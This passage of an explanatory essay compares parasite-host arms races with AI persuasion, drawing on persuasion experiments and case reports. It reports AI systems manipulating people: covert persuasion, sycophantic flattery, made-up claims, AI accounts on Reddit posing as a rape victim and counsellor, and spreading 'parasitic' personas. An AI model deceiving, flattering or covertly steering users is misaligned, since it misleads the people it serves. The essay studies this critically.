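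Real birds do throw out their own eggs by mistake, as Pamminger and colleagues note. They cite work on reed warblers by Davies and colleagues (1996), which concluded that the birds should reject well-matched cuckoo eggs only where cuckoos are common enough for the benefit to outweigh such mistakes. Rejection should therefore be more common in places with more cuckoos. Many studies have found this, but a 2010 study of bramblings found similar defences in populations that faced different numbers of cuckoos. Birds moving between the populations might have kept their defences alike.

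False alarms can't explain every accepted egg. Magpie-robins kept about half of the blue models, although none of their own eggs looked like that. For such an egg f is close to zero, so rejecting it should benefit the host however rare cuckoos are, unless throwing eggs out has some other drawback. Some magpie-robins may never have evolved the ability to recognise foreign eggs, and if cuckoos seldom lay in their nests, selection for that ability would be weak (the *rare-enemy effect*).

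Where cuckoos are uncommon and their eggs closely match the host's, accepting a cuckoo egg can be the host's best option, even if it is able to reject one. If hosts evolve to accept every egg, cuckoos with still better mimicry have no advantage over the others, so mimicry may stop improving while it is still imperfect.

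## Why do slower-evolving hosts survive faster-evolving parasites?

Cuckoos breed at a similar pace to the birds that raise their young, but many parasites breed much faster than their hosts. A bacterium may divide several times a day inside an animal that takes a year to reproduce. Natural selection changes inherited traits from one generation to the next, so it can act on the parasite many more times each year than on the host.

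The breeder's equation, R = h² × S, which gave the expected response of Hafer-Hahmann's copepods, shows how much this could matter. R is the response in one generation, so multiplying it by the number of generations in a year gives the response per year. Take an invented host that breeds once a year and changes by 0.3 standard deviations per generation (a standard deviation measures the typical spread among individuals). Its parasite changes by only 0.05 per generation but breeds every two weeks:

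host: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 standard deviations a year

parasite: 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 standard deviations a year

The parasite responds only a sixth as much as the host in each generation, but it changes more than four times as fast per year. After ten years it would have gained ten standard deviations on the host.

Parasites often have larger populations too, so useful mutations turn up sooner. If one birth in ten million carries a particular mutation, it would appear about 100 times per generation among a billion microbes, but only about once every 1,000 generations among 10,000 hosts.

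Some manipulators have longer generations than their hosts, including the tapeworm that manipulates copepods. But hosts of bacteria, viruses and many other small parasites should lose quickly by this calculation, and most of these hosts have survived.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

The strength of selection on each side was an input to the calculation. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, argued that it can differ because losing does more harm to one side than to the other. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. All else equal, selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should stay ahead. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

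Parasites usually have more to lose than their hosts. According to the evolutionary biology website Frozen Evolution, a parasite that fails against its host generally dies, whereas the host generally loses only part of its fitness. A cuckoo chick dies if its hosts throw it out, but birds that raise one can often nest again. When a parasite manipulates its host into being eaten or drowned, the host's life is at stake too. In a single encounter between a cricket and a hairworm, for example, both have about as much to lose.

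Every adult hairworm has met a host, but many crickets never meet a hairworm. This weakens selection on the crickets' defences, an example of the rare-enemy effect that Dawkins described in 1982. S in the breeder's equation is an average over the whole population, so if the host above responds by 0.3 when every host meets the parasite, it responds by about 0.03 when one in ten does.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both effects into one model. Prey die at a rate μ₁ from causes other than the predator, and predators die at a rate μ₂ from causes other than hunger. Each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, a share p of them succeed, and there are n prey for each predator. The average lifespans are then

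prey: 1 / (μ₁ + ap/n)

predator: 1 / (μ₂ + b/(ap))

where b is how easily failed hunts lead to a predator's death. McLean and colleagues measured selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p in the animal's favour. By this measure, selection is stronger on the prey when

b < (ap)² × μ₂ / (n × μ₁)

A low b represents the life-dinner principle, because it means that predators survive missed meals. The rare-enemy effect works in the opposite direction and is represented by n. Suppose a = 1, p = 0.5, b = 0.1 and both death rates are 1. With one prey animal per predator, selection is twice as strong on the prey as on the predator. With ten, it is 3.5 times as strong on the predator, and it is equally strong on both at 2.5. Prey usually outnumber their predators by much more than that, so McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle is easily overridden.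 They add that food-web studies find that traits for catching prey typically evolve much faster than traits for avoiding capture.

Relative numbers should matter for parasites as well. A tapeworm that infects few copepods, and dies if it fails to leave its host, should be under much stronger selection than the copepods. Together, this stronger selection and the parasite's faster evolution make the host's position look worse than the difference in speed alone does.

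### Losing the race without dying out

A second model from the same paper shows why the parasite's lead need not grow by a standard deviation every year. In this model, the faster animal wins each encounter, and running speeds vary within both species. If the species are equally fast on average, half of all attacks succeed. The model's formula gives a success rate of 76% when predators are one standard deviation faster, 92% at two and 98% at three. At a lead of three standard deviations, a small increase in speed raises the chance of a kill only about a tenth as much as it does when the species are equally fast.

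When one species is far ahead, selection weakens on both. A slightly faster fox hardly catches more rabbits if it already catches nearly all it chases, and a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught. In the numerical results, the lead often settled at a constant size while both species kept getting faster. Either species could end up ahead, including the one with longer generations. The paper also cites earlier theory in which faster evolution always helps in antagonistic relationships, so evolving faster can still be an advantage.

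When prey were common enough, predators evolved to succeed in nearly every attack, but prey never evolved to escape nearly every attack. Predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve, while prey that almost always lose are under little selection if few of them ever meet a predator.

Hosts can survive a better-adapted parasite mainly because the parasite meets few of them. Suppose a parasite defeats every host it meets but meets only 2% of the host population in each generation. The population loses at most 2% of its reproduction, and the parasite can't raise this figure by getting better at defeating hosts unless it also finds more of them.

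A parasite that kills many hosts also runs short of them. In standard models of infection, the number of new infections each infection causes is proportional to host density. If each infection causes three more when hosts are at full density, it causes fewer than one on average once density falls below a third of that level, and the parasite declines before it reaches the last hosts.

This protection can fail if the parasite also lives in a more common species, because the parasite then doesn't decline when the host does. Dawkins and Krebs listed extinction as one way an arms race can end. Biologists mostly study hosts that still exist, which makes hosts look better at surviving than they have been.

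### Do parasites do better on local hosts?

If shorter generations keep parasites ahead of their hosts in evolution, parasites should infect local hosts better than they infect hosts of the same species from elsewhere. Biologists call this local adaptation, and they test for it by collecting hosts and parasites from several places and exposing each group of hosts to each group of parasites in the laboratory.

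*A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation* (Greischar and Koskella, 2007) pooled 54 experimental studies covering 57 host-parasite pairings. In theory, parasites that migrate more, reproduce more often or do more harm should show more local adaptation. Studies did report local adaptation significantly more often when the parasites migrated more than their hosts than when they migrated relatively little.

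Hoeksema and Forde (2008) found a similar result in a separate analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Local Adaptation between Interacting Species*. Among experiments with a fully reciprocal design, parasites were significantly adapted to local hosts only where they moved between populations more than the hosts did. In an earlier presentation of the work, *The role of biology and biologists* (2007), they reported that the relative generation times of host and parasite did not explain significant variation in how well parasites infected local hosts.

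Migration probably matters because immigrants carry gene variants that the local parasites lack, and extra generations don't help a population without useful variation.

I would be wrong to treat the result on generation time as proof that speed is irrelevant.

 

The sample was small, with 29 cross-infection studies according to NESCent, the research centre where Hoeksema worked. When Hoeksema and Forde added experiments without a reciprocal design, no species trait, including migration, explained significant variation.

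Local adaptation is also an imperfect measure of whether the host or the parasite is ahead. Lively (2018) notes that a host, unlike other habitats, evolves in response to whatever adapts to it, which may be why results are so mixed. A parasite that infected hosts everywhere equally well would show no local adaptation. *Complex adaptive responses during antagonistic coevolution*, a study of flour beetles and a single-celled parasite, found no local adaptation. It cites work in which viruses specialised on bacteria that could not evolve, but gained a broader range of hosts when the bacteria evolved too. Sometimes the host adapts locally instead. In *Host population bottlenecks drive parasite extinction during antagonistic coevolution*, bacteria resisted their own viruses better than foreign ones, and this advantage was greatest in the populations the experimenters had kept largest.

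### Bacteria that viruses could not follow

*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) reports that bacteria often win in the laboratory against phages, the viruses that infect them. Phages should be hard for hosts to resist, because they multiply quickly and mutate slightly more often than bacteria do.

Hosts and parasites need different kinds of mutation. A phage has to attach to a particular molecule on the bacterium's surface, and the bacterium can become resistant by altering or losing that molecule. The phage must then gain the ability to attach to something else, which is harder because many mutations can break a molecule but few let a phage attach to a new one.

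In 1985, Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin calculated how often a phage able to infect the resistant bacteria would arise in a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre. The expected rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour across the whole population, or one every 62,500 hours (just over seven years). Resistance also leaves the phages with few bacteria to reproduce in, so their numbers fall and the wait gets longer.

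Phages often persist in such cultures, but Dennehy doubts that this shows coevolution. Some vulnerable bacteria probably shelter in films on the walls of the vessel and sustain a few phages. When experimenters prevented the films by repeatedly moving the culture to fresh vessels, the phages died out.

Other phages can keep up with their hosts. Marston and colleagues followed a marine cyanobacterium (a bacterium that photosynthesises) and its phage for six months and saw at least four rounds of resistance and renewed infection. The seven-year wait is therefore specific to one pairing of phage and host.

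Resistance can also have a drawback that doesn't show up in the laboratory. The plant bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola* escapes one phage by losing the hair-like structures that the phage attaches to. It grows just as well without them in a flask, but it uses them to hold on to leaves.

### Why mixed hosts are harder to adapt to

A parasite can also fall behind when its hosts differ from each other, because a change that helps it in one host may not help in another. Agha, Gross and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adaptation of a Chytrid Parasite to Its Cyanobacterial Host*, using a chytrid (a microscopic fungus with swimming spores) that kills the cyanobacterium *Planktothrix*.

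The fungus had lived on one strain of *Planktothrix* in the laboratory for nine years. Agha and colleagues moved it to two new strains, each grown alone, and to an equal mixture of six strains. They kept some on the original strain for comparison. Each treatment began with five replicate cultures. Every two weeks for 200 days, they transferred the fungus to fresh hosts that had not been exposed to it, so only the fungus could evolve.

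At first the fungus did worse on all the new hosts than on its old one. After 100 days its transmission, relative to the old host, had not detectably improved on any of them. After 200 days it had improved on both of the uniform strains (p = 0.037 and 0.036) but not detectably on the mixture (p = 0.263).

This evidence is only suggestive, because two p-values just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and one above it do not show that the treatments differed from each other. The fungus did adapt to the mixture in one way, with more spores attaching to each infected host (p = 0.004), but this did not measurably improve its transmission. In an earlier experiment, a different chytrid also adapted to uniform but not mixed populations of its host, a diatom (a single-celled alga).

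Agha and colleagues conclude that host diversity prevents the parasite from adapting, or at least slows it. A rough calculation shows that slowing would be enough to keep a helpful mutation from becoming common during their experiment. Suppose a mutation raises the fungus's transmission by 30% on one host strain and has no effect on the others. In a mixture of six strains, its average advantage is 5%. If one spore in 100,000 carries the mutation at the start, it would make up half the population after about 44 generations on that strain alone and about 236 on the mixture. The fungus takes 1 to 1.5 days per generation, so the experiment lasted roughly 130 to 200 generations, which is long enough for the mutation to reach half the population on the single strain but not on the mixture.

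If the mutation also lowered transmission by 6% on each of the other five strains, it would have no advantage in the mixture and would not spread. The experiment showed little sign of such a trade-off, at least with the original host. Fungi that had adapted to new strains still transmitted just as well on that host.

Sex keeps producing this kind of diversity. Suppose that a parasite must match its host at ten genes, each with two equally common versions. A female that clones herself passes on all ten unchanged, so a parasite that matches her also matches all her offspring. If each offspring instead takes every gene at random from one of two unrelated parents, the chance of a match with the mother is three quarters at each gene and about 6% at all ten. (Real animals carry two copies of most genes, which changes the figure but not the principle.)

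According to the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites that evolve in response to their hosts favour sex, because they adapt to common types of host and sex keeps producing rare ones. A New Zealand snail with both sexual and asexual females offers some support. *Coevolutionary hotspots and coldspots for host sex and parasite local adaptation* reports that flukes were better at infecting local snails from the shallow margins of lakes, where sexual snails are more common, but not those from deep water. The pattern held across two years and three lakes. Shallow and deep water differ in many other ways, though, so parasites may not be the reason sex persists there.

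*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* notes that sex, mutation and immigration can help either hosts or parasites, depending on which gain more genetic variation from them.

### Defences that change within a lifetime

Vertebrates have a defence that evolves inside the body. Their white blood cells carry an enormous variety of receptors, which the body assembles partly at random. When a parasite arrives, the few cells whose receptors bind to it multiply. Those that make antibodies also mutate as they divide, and the ones that bind best multiply most. Because this selection acts on cells that can divide more than once a day, a person who takes decades to reproduce can make better-fitting antibodies within weeks.

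The parasite may still change during the infection. Dennehy mentions a monkey virus related to HIV that escapes white blood cells by mutating the fragments they recognise, sometimes by changing a single letter of its genetic code. The immunity a host builds up is also mostly lost when it dies. A mother can pass on antibodies that last for months, but her offspring have to build their own responses, while the parasite's descendants inherit its adaptations.

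The immune system mainly resists infection. It could help against manipulation by killing the parasite, and since antibodies can neutralise toxins, they might also neutralise a substance that a parasite releases into the blood to change its host's behaviour.

Most of the well-known manipulated hosts are insects and crustaceans, which lack this system but can still adjust their behaviour. Parasitoid flies, for example, drive leaf-cutter ants to forage at night. de Roode and Lefèvre also describe golden egg bugs, which lay their eggs on each other's backs and lay fewer when a wasp that attacks the eggs is around. These responses take hours or days, not generations. But they are inherited reactions to familiar signs of danger, so they may be useless against an enemy that gives no such sign.

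Learning can cover new dangers, but most infections cause symptoms too late for an animal to learn from them.

### How far behind is the defender?

These defences differ most in how quickly they change. The response lag is the time between a change in the manipulator and the defender's matching change. Suppose the manipulator changes at a steady speed v, and the defender catches up completely every τ units of time. The gap is zero just after an update and grows to vτ just before the next one, so on average it is

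vτ / 2

If the defender also needs a time D to prepare each update, the update is already out of date by vD when it arrives, and the average gap is v(D + τ/2). For the parasite in the first calculation, which changes by 1.3 standard deviations a year, this gives:

| Defender catches up | Average gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Every ten years | 6.5 |
| Every year | 0.65 |
| Every two weeks, after two weeks of preparation | 0.075 |
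| Every two weeks, at once | 0.025 |

The formula assumes that the defender can catch up fully. The host in that calculation breeds every year but moves only 0.3 each time, so its gap keeps growing. The steady speed is also a simplification, because a manipulator may stay the same for years and then change suddenly when a mutation appears. Lags can also be long for reasons unrelated to the speed of selection. In Samoa, it took a century for butterflies to acquire the gene that saved their male offspring.

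In nature, parasites can lag behind their hosts in adaptation even when they breed faster. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes phages on the leaves of horse chestnut trees that infected bacteria from the recent past better than bacteria collected at the same time as the phages, apparently because the bacteria had since evolved resistance. The phages also did worse against bacteria from four months earlier, which suggests that they had become less able to infect older hosts as they adapted to newer ones.

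Halving v reduces the gap as much as halving τ does, so a host population that cannot evolve faster can still gain by slowing its parasites' evolution. In the example where a mutation helped the parasite on one host strain in six, mixing the strains slowed the mutation's spread about fivefold. Keeping parasites rare also slows their evolution, because fewer parasites produce fewer useful mutations.

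Some defences work without the host having to keep up with the parasite's evolution, so the parasite's faster pace hardly affects them. Tolerance reduces the damage a parasite does, and a brain with redundant circuits can keep working whichever one a parasite disturbs. A cockroach that keeps its neck out of a jewel wasp's reach is safe from the sting however the venom changes.

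## Do the limits on parasites also hold for AI systems that influence people?

People can also face influence that adapts faster than they do, and some of it now comes from chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies. A campaign, company or government can use these models for optimized influence, which means selecting messages or conversations, or training the models that produce them, for their measured effect on what people believe or do.

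A chatbot doesn't feed on its user or reproduce, and engineers change it more than natural selection does, so the limits on parasites don't necessarily apply to it. Researchers have begun to measure how strong, cheap, precise and fast AI influence is, so we can check each limit separately.

### How persuasive is AI in experiments?

The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and participants were not told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

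The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, and most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in participants' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
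| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any stage of their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and this number closely predicted persuasion across conditions (R² = 0.89). Slower, shorter replies differ from the originals in other ways too, so the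 experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the paper oversells this result, because people who give away part of a £1 windfall may not behave the same way with larger sums of their own money.

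Most of the effect had faded when the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

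Other experiments also show that AI conversations can change minds, but not all of them found AI more persuasive than people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which talking to an AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do. Linch cites a 2025 analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Those studies used older models, and some tested single messages, which are less persuasive than conversations.

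People may also defend themselves less against a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI.

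### What happens outside experiments?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to pay attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't agreed to. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

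Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

These figures are on nearly the same scale as the worm data in Hafer-Hahmann's meta-analysis, where infective worms changed their hosts by 0.72 on average. If views follow a bell curve, a random person who had the open conversation would be further towards the AI's side than a random person who had none about 60% of the time. The equivalent figure is 51% for quiet persuasion and about 70% for the worms. Attitudes and a gammarid's swimming are very different things to measure, but by this comparison one attentive conversation had a moderate effect and quiet persuasion had almost none.

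Kalla tested one policy, and users who rarely raised it would have seen few of the chatbot's arguments. The result is therefore better evidence of how rarely ordinary conversation gives a persuader a chance to argue than of how good the arguments were.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, and that Republicans, who lost heavily, spent most of it. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from each other.

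Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes from evidence like this that AI's success at persuading people in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. But an election is a poor experiment, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements also weren't conversations, which is where AI persuades best.

Tadepalli's most useful figure comes from a campaign that did use chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 of every 100,000 voters would reply, and 170 to 340 would have long exchanges. Even if every long exchange moved a voter by the 12.9 points seen in the experiments, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be at most 0.04 points. Low exposure protects these voters, as it protects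 hosts that seldom meet a parasite.

The best evidence against this reassuring view is a covert test on Reddit that Linch describes. Researchers in Zurich used OpenAI's GPT-4o to post on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash, so the result is hard to check, and people who visit such a forum have already offered their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world. He guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly understood, lies between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional.

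### Does persuading cost an AI anything?

In the earlier model, the resources needed for manipulation hold a parasite back only if they are a large share of what it has. An organisation that already runs a chatbot uses a tiny share of its resources to generate a few hundred more words, so resource use gives it almost no reason to hold back.

Better persuasion doesn't require a very large model either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They estimated how much each of several changes added to a model's effect on people's views.

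- Ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points.
- Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Some strategies drawn from psychology, such as reframing the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction.
- A *reward model* added 2.3 points to freely available models. This is a second program, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one.
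- The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too alike to offer much choice.
- Personal information about the participant added 0.4 points.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of one small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model.

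Reaching people is still expensive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign about a quarter to a half of the cost, but persuasion would still be far from free.

### Is AI influence imprecise?

Manipulation by parasites can also expose the host to the wrong predators. The best-measured side effect of AI persuasion is that the model makes more false claims. About 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

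| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models train on earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 replaces that of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions tell a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

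The evidence suggests that inaccuracy usually doesn't put people off, so it usually doesn't limit persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05). False and accurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Lying doesn't seem to help either, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The false claims are probably a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

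Inaccuracy becomes a disadvantage when somebody checks. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* reports a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used a fake health assistant that gave them false information. Offering a way to verify its claims had almost no effect by itself. Participants who checked the claims trusted the assistant much less, but only half checked when they had a free choice. So the loss of accuracy limits a persuader much more when it faces fact-checkers or an informed opponent than when it is alone with a user.

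Persuasion is also imprecise because a changed opinion may not lead to the behaviour the persuader wants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, this earlier work also showed that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at prompting action. A developer who trained a model to shift survey answers might therefore get little change in what people do. Research on parasites has a similar gap between changed host behaviour and actual predation.

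But variety among people seems to protect them less from AI persuasion than a mixture of host strains protects cyanobacteria from the chytrid fungus. In the 2025 study, tailoring arguments to the individual barely mattered. In the 2026 study, the same fact-heavy approach beat human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 groups of participants, divided by characteristics such as age and politics. This may not hold for other kinds of persuasion.

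### How fast does it change?

Parasites evolve over generations. AI systems change in three ways, each at its own speed.

Within a conversation, a chatbot responds in less than a second to what the user has just written, so it can answer each objection as it comes up. But the underlying model normally stays the same, so the chatbot doesn't learn from one user how to persuade the next.

*Retraining* changes the model for everyone. In the three experiments of the 2025 study, researchers collected conversations, trained reward models on them and tested the results on new people in a little over five months, from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025. The GPT-4o version of 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one of 6 August 2024, although the two seem to be the same size. Companies can also move faster. OpenAI released another update on 25 April, 29 days after the March version, and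 began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users too much.

New models arrive every few months. The 2026 experiments used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, released in August 2025 and February 2026. But a newer or larger model isn't always more persuasive. In the 2025 study, the March version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both thought to be much larger.

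So an AI system that influences people can change about once a month, which makes a one-year delay in responding long. Measuring the influence is also slow. By the time Hackenburg and colleagues had measured how much of an effect remained after ten months, several of the models they had tested had successors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether this speed helps AI systems the way it helps a parasite. A virus benefits from mutating because its host's defence no longer matches it. To show the same for AI, researchers would have to teach people to resist a model, retrain the model against those people, and measure how much of its effect returned.

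### Influence that nobody intended

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. Influence can also arise because training happens to reward it.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. After choosing an answer, they received an AI response that agreed or disagreed with it. Agreement made them more confident, while disagreement didn't significantly reduce their confidence but did make them less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

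A company that trains its model on users' ratings, or on how often they return, will reward agreement even if nobody there wants to influence anyone. This seems to be part of what happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

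A campaign tries to move people towards a chosen view, whereas a flattering chatbot makes them surer of whatever they already think. By this report's definition, the chatbot's accidental influence is not optimized influence unless someone selects for the effect on beliefs, but it may still do harm.

### Can an AI be a parasite?

Some writers think that certain AI behaviour has gone beyond flattery. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay of September 2025, Lopez described "Spiral Personas", often mystical characters that chatbots take on with some users. The personas spread through texts called seeds and spores, which users post online and which can bring out a similar character in another chatbot. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts, also reports people posting on behalf of AIs. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* would extend the term "parasitic AI" to any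 system that uses people merely as a means to a machine's goals, as the zombie-ant fungus uses ants.

In replies to readers of *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez wrote that she had tried to say most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so. Many users felt hopeful and energised, but she thought the AI had encouraged an inflated sense of their own importance. She also argued that a user's consent doesn't affect whether the persona is a parasite. That is consistent with the biological definition, which depends on what the parasite gains.

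The difficulty is showing that the persona gains anything. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the fieldwork but argues that the essay relies on two of its claims more than its wording suggests. *Persona Parasitology* finds the comparison fruitful but notes important differences, and examines what the comparison predicts.

The tests used on worms suggest alternative explanations to check. The persona may be a side effect of a model trained to please, or users who already like mysticism may be pursuing a project of their own. Public posts can't show which explanation is right, just as a survey of wild copepods couldn't for the worms. They also leave out everyone who saw a seed and ignored it.

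A persona would count as a parasite only if its texts varied and the ones that lead users to repost them became more common for that reason. This could happen without the AI intending it, as it does in hairworms. A researcher could test this by giving volunteers the same chatbot and seed texts that are identical except that some ask to be shared, then counting the copies of each. Until someone does, "parasitic" is a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis about a small group of users.

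### Competition and the developer's interests

Competition limits AI influence regardless of how well a model argues. If both sides in an election have equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect may cancel out, although voters who talk to only one side's chatbot still shift toward that side.

A general-purpose chatbot faces the least competition because, unlike a strain of gut bacteria, it has no rivals inside the conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could therefore pass to the companies that supply the models, even if every customer has equal access, because those companies can decide which positions a model will argue for.

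The other limit is the developer's interest in keeping its users. A company that covertly pushed users towards some view would risk losing them if they found out, much as a fluke in the tip of a cockle's foot risks being eaten by the wrong animal. The Michigan results suggest that users may drift away even when an AI system disagrees with them openly. But the same interest encourages flattery, and it does not restrain a group that runs its own copy of a freely available model. No one has measured how strongly this limit restrains companies.

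The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated conversations. Kalla's participants met quiet arguments for eight weeks, but studies of open conversations, which work best, have mostly tested only one per person. In the 2025 study, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If every monthly conversation moved someone by a further 12.9 points and 40% of the total carried over each time, that person's view would eventually swing between 21.5 points from where it started, just after a conversation, and 8.6 points, just before the next, instead of sinking back to 1.9. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. People may instead get bored, hear the same facts again or stop replying, and experiments have not yet shown whether they do.

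## Can people learn to resist optimized influence?

How far repeated conversations with an AI could move someone depends partly on how well that person resists, and people start with some defences. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them. People depend on communication, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and speakers can often gain by misleading. Listeners therefore have to judge a speaker's honesty as well as their knowledge of the subject.

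The main objection is that people don't become good at vigilance just because they need it, especially against a new kind of speaker. People judge honesty partly from a speaker's motives and track record, and chatbot users usually can't see who wrote the chatbot's instructions or what the writer wants. In the experiments on AI persuasion, participants were barely more likely to suspect a lie when more of the claims were false.

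Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to persuade against their interests. He says propaganda and election campaigns mostly fail when they push against what people already believe or want, and false rumours spread mainly when they do little harm to those who believe them. His view fits the eight-week experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued about economic policy and changed almost nobody's mind.

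But people can only protect interests that they recognise. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which researchers randomly picked one product in five as "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Participants chose one 22.4% of the time when a search page promoted these products through their placement, and 55.5% of the time when a chatbot argued for them, even with a "Sponsored" label and a briefing. The sponsored products were no better than the others on average, so the chatbot changed many people's choices without improving them. Mercier could reply that people had little reason to resist, because picking one product over a similar one does little harm.

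People also learn from experience with sellers. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that consumers build up *persuasion knowledge*, an understanding of how others try to influence them, and can resist an attempt once they recognise it. A shopper who knows that "only two left" is a sales tactic can discount it. This defence requires the shopper to notice the attempt. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot became less persuasive when told to hide its intent, but participants still chose sponsored products 40.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

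### A weakened dose of manipulation

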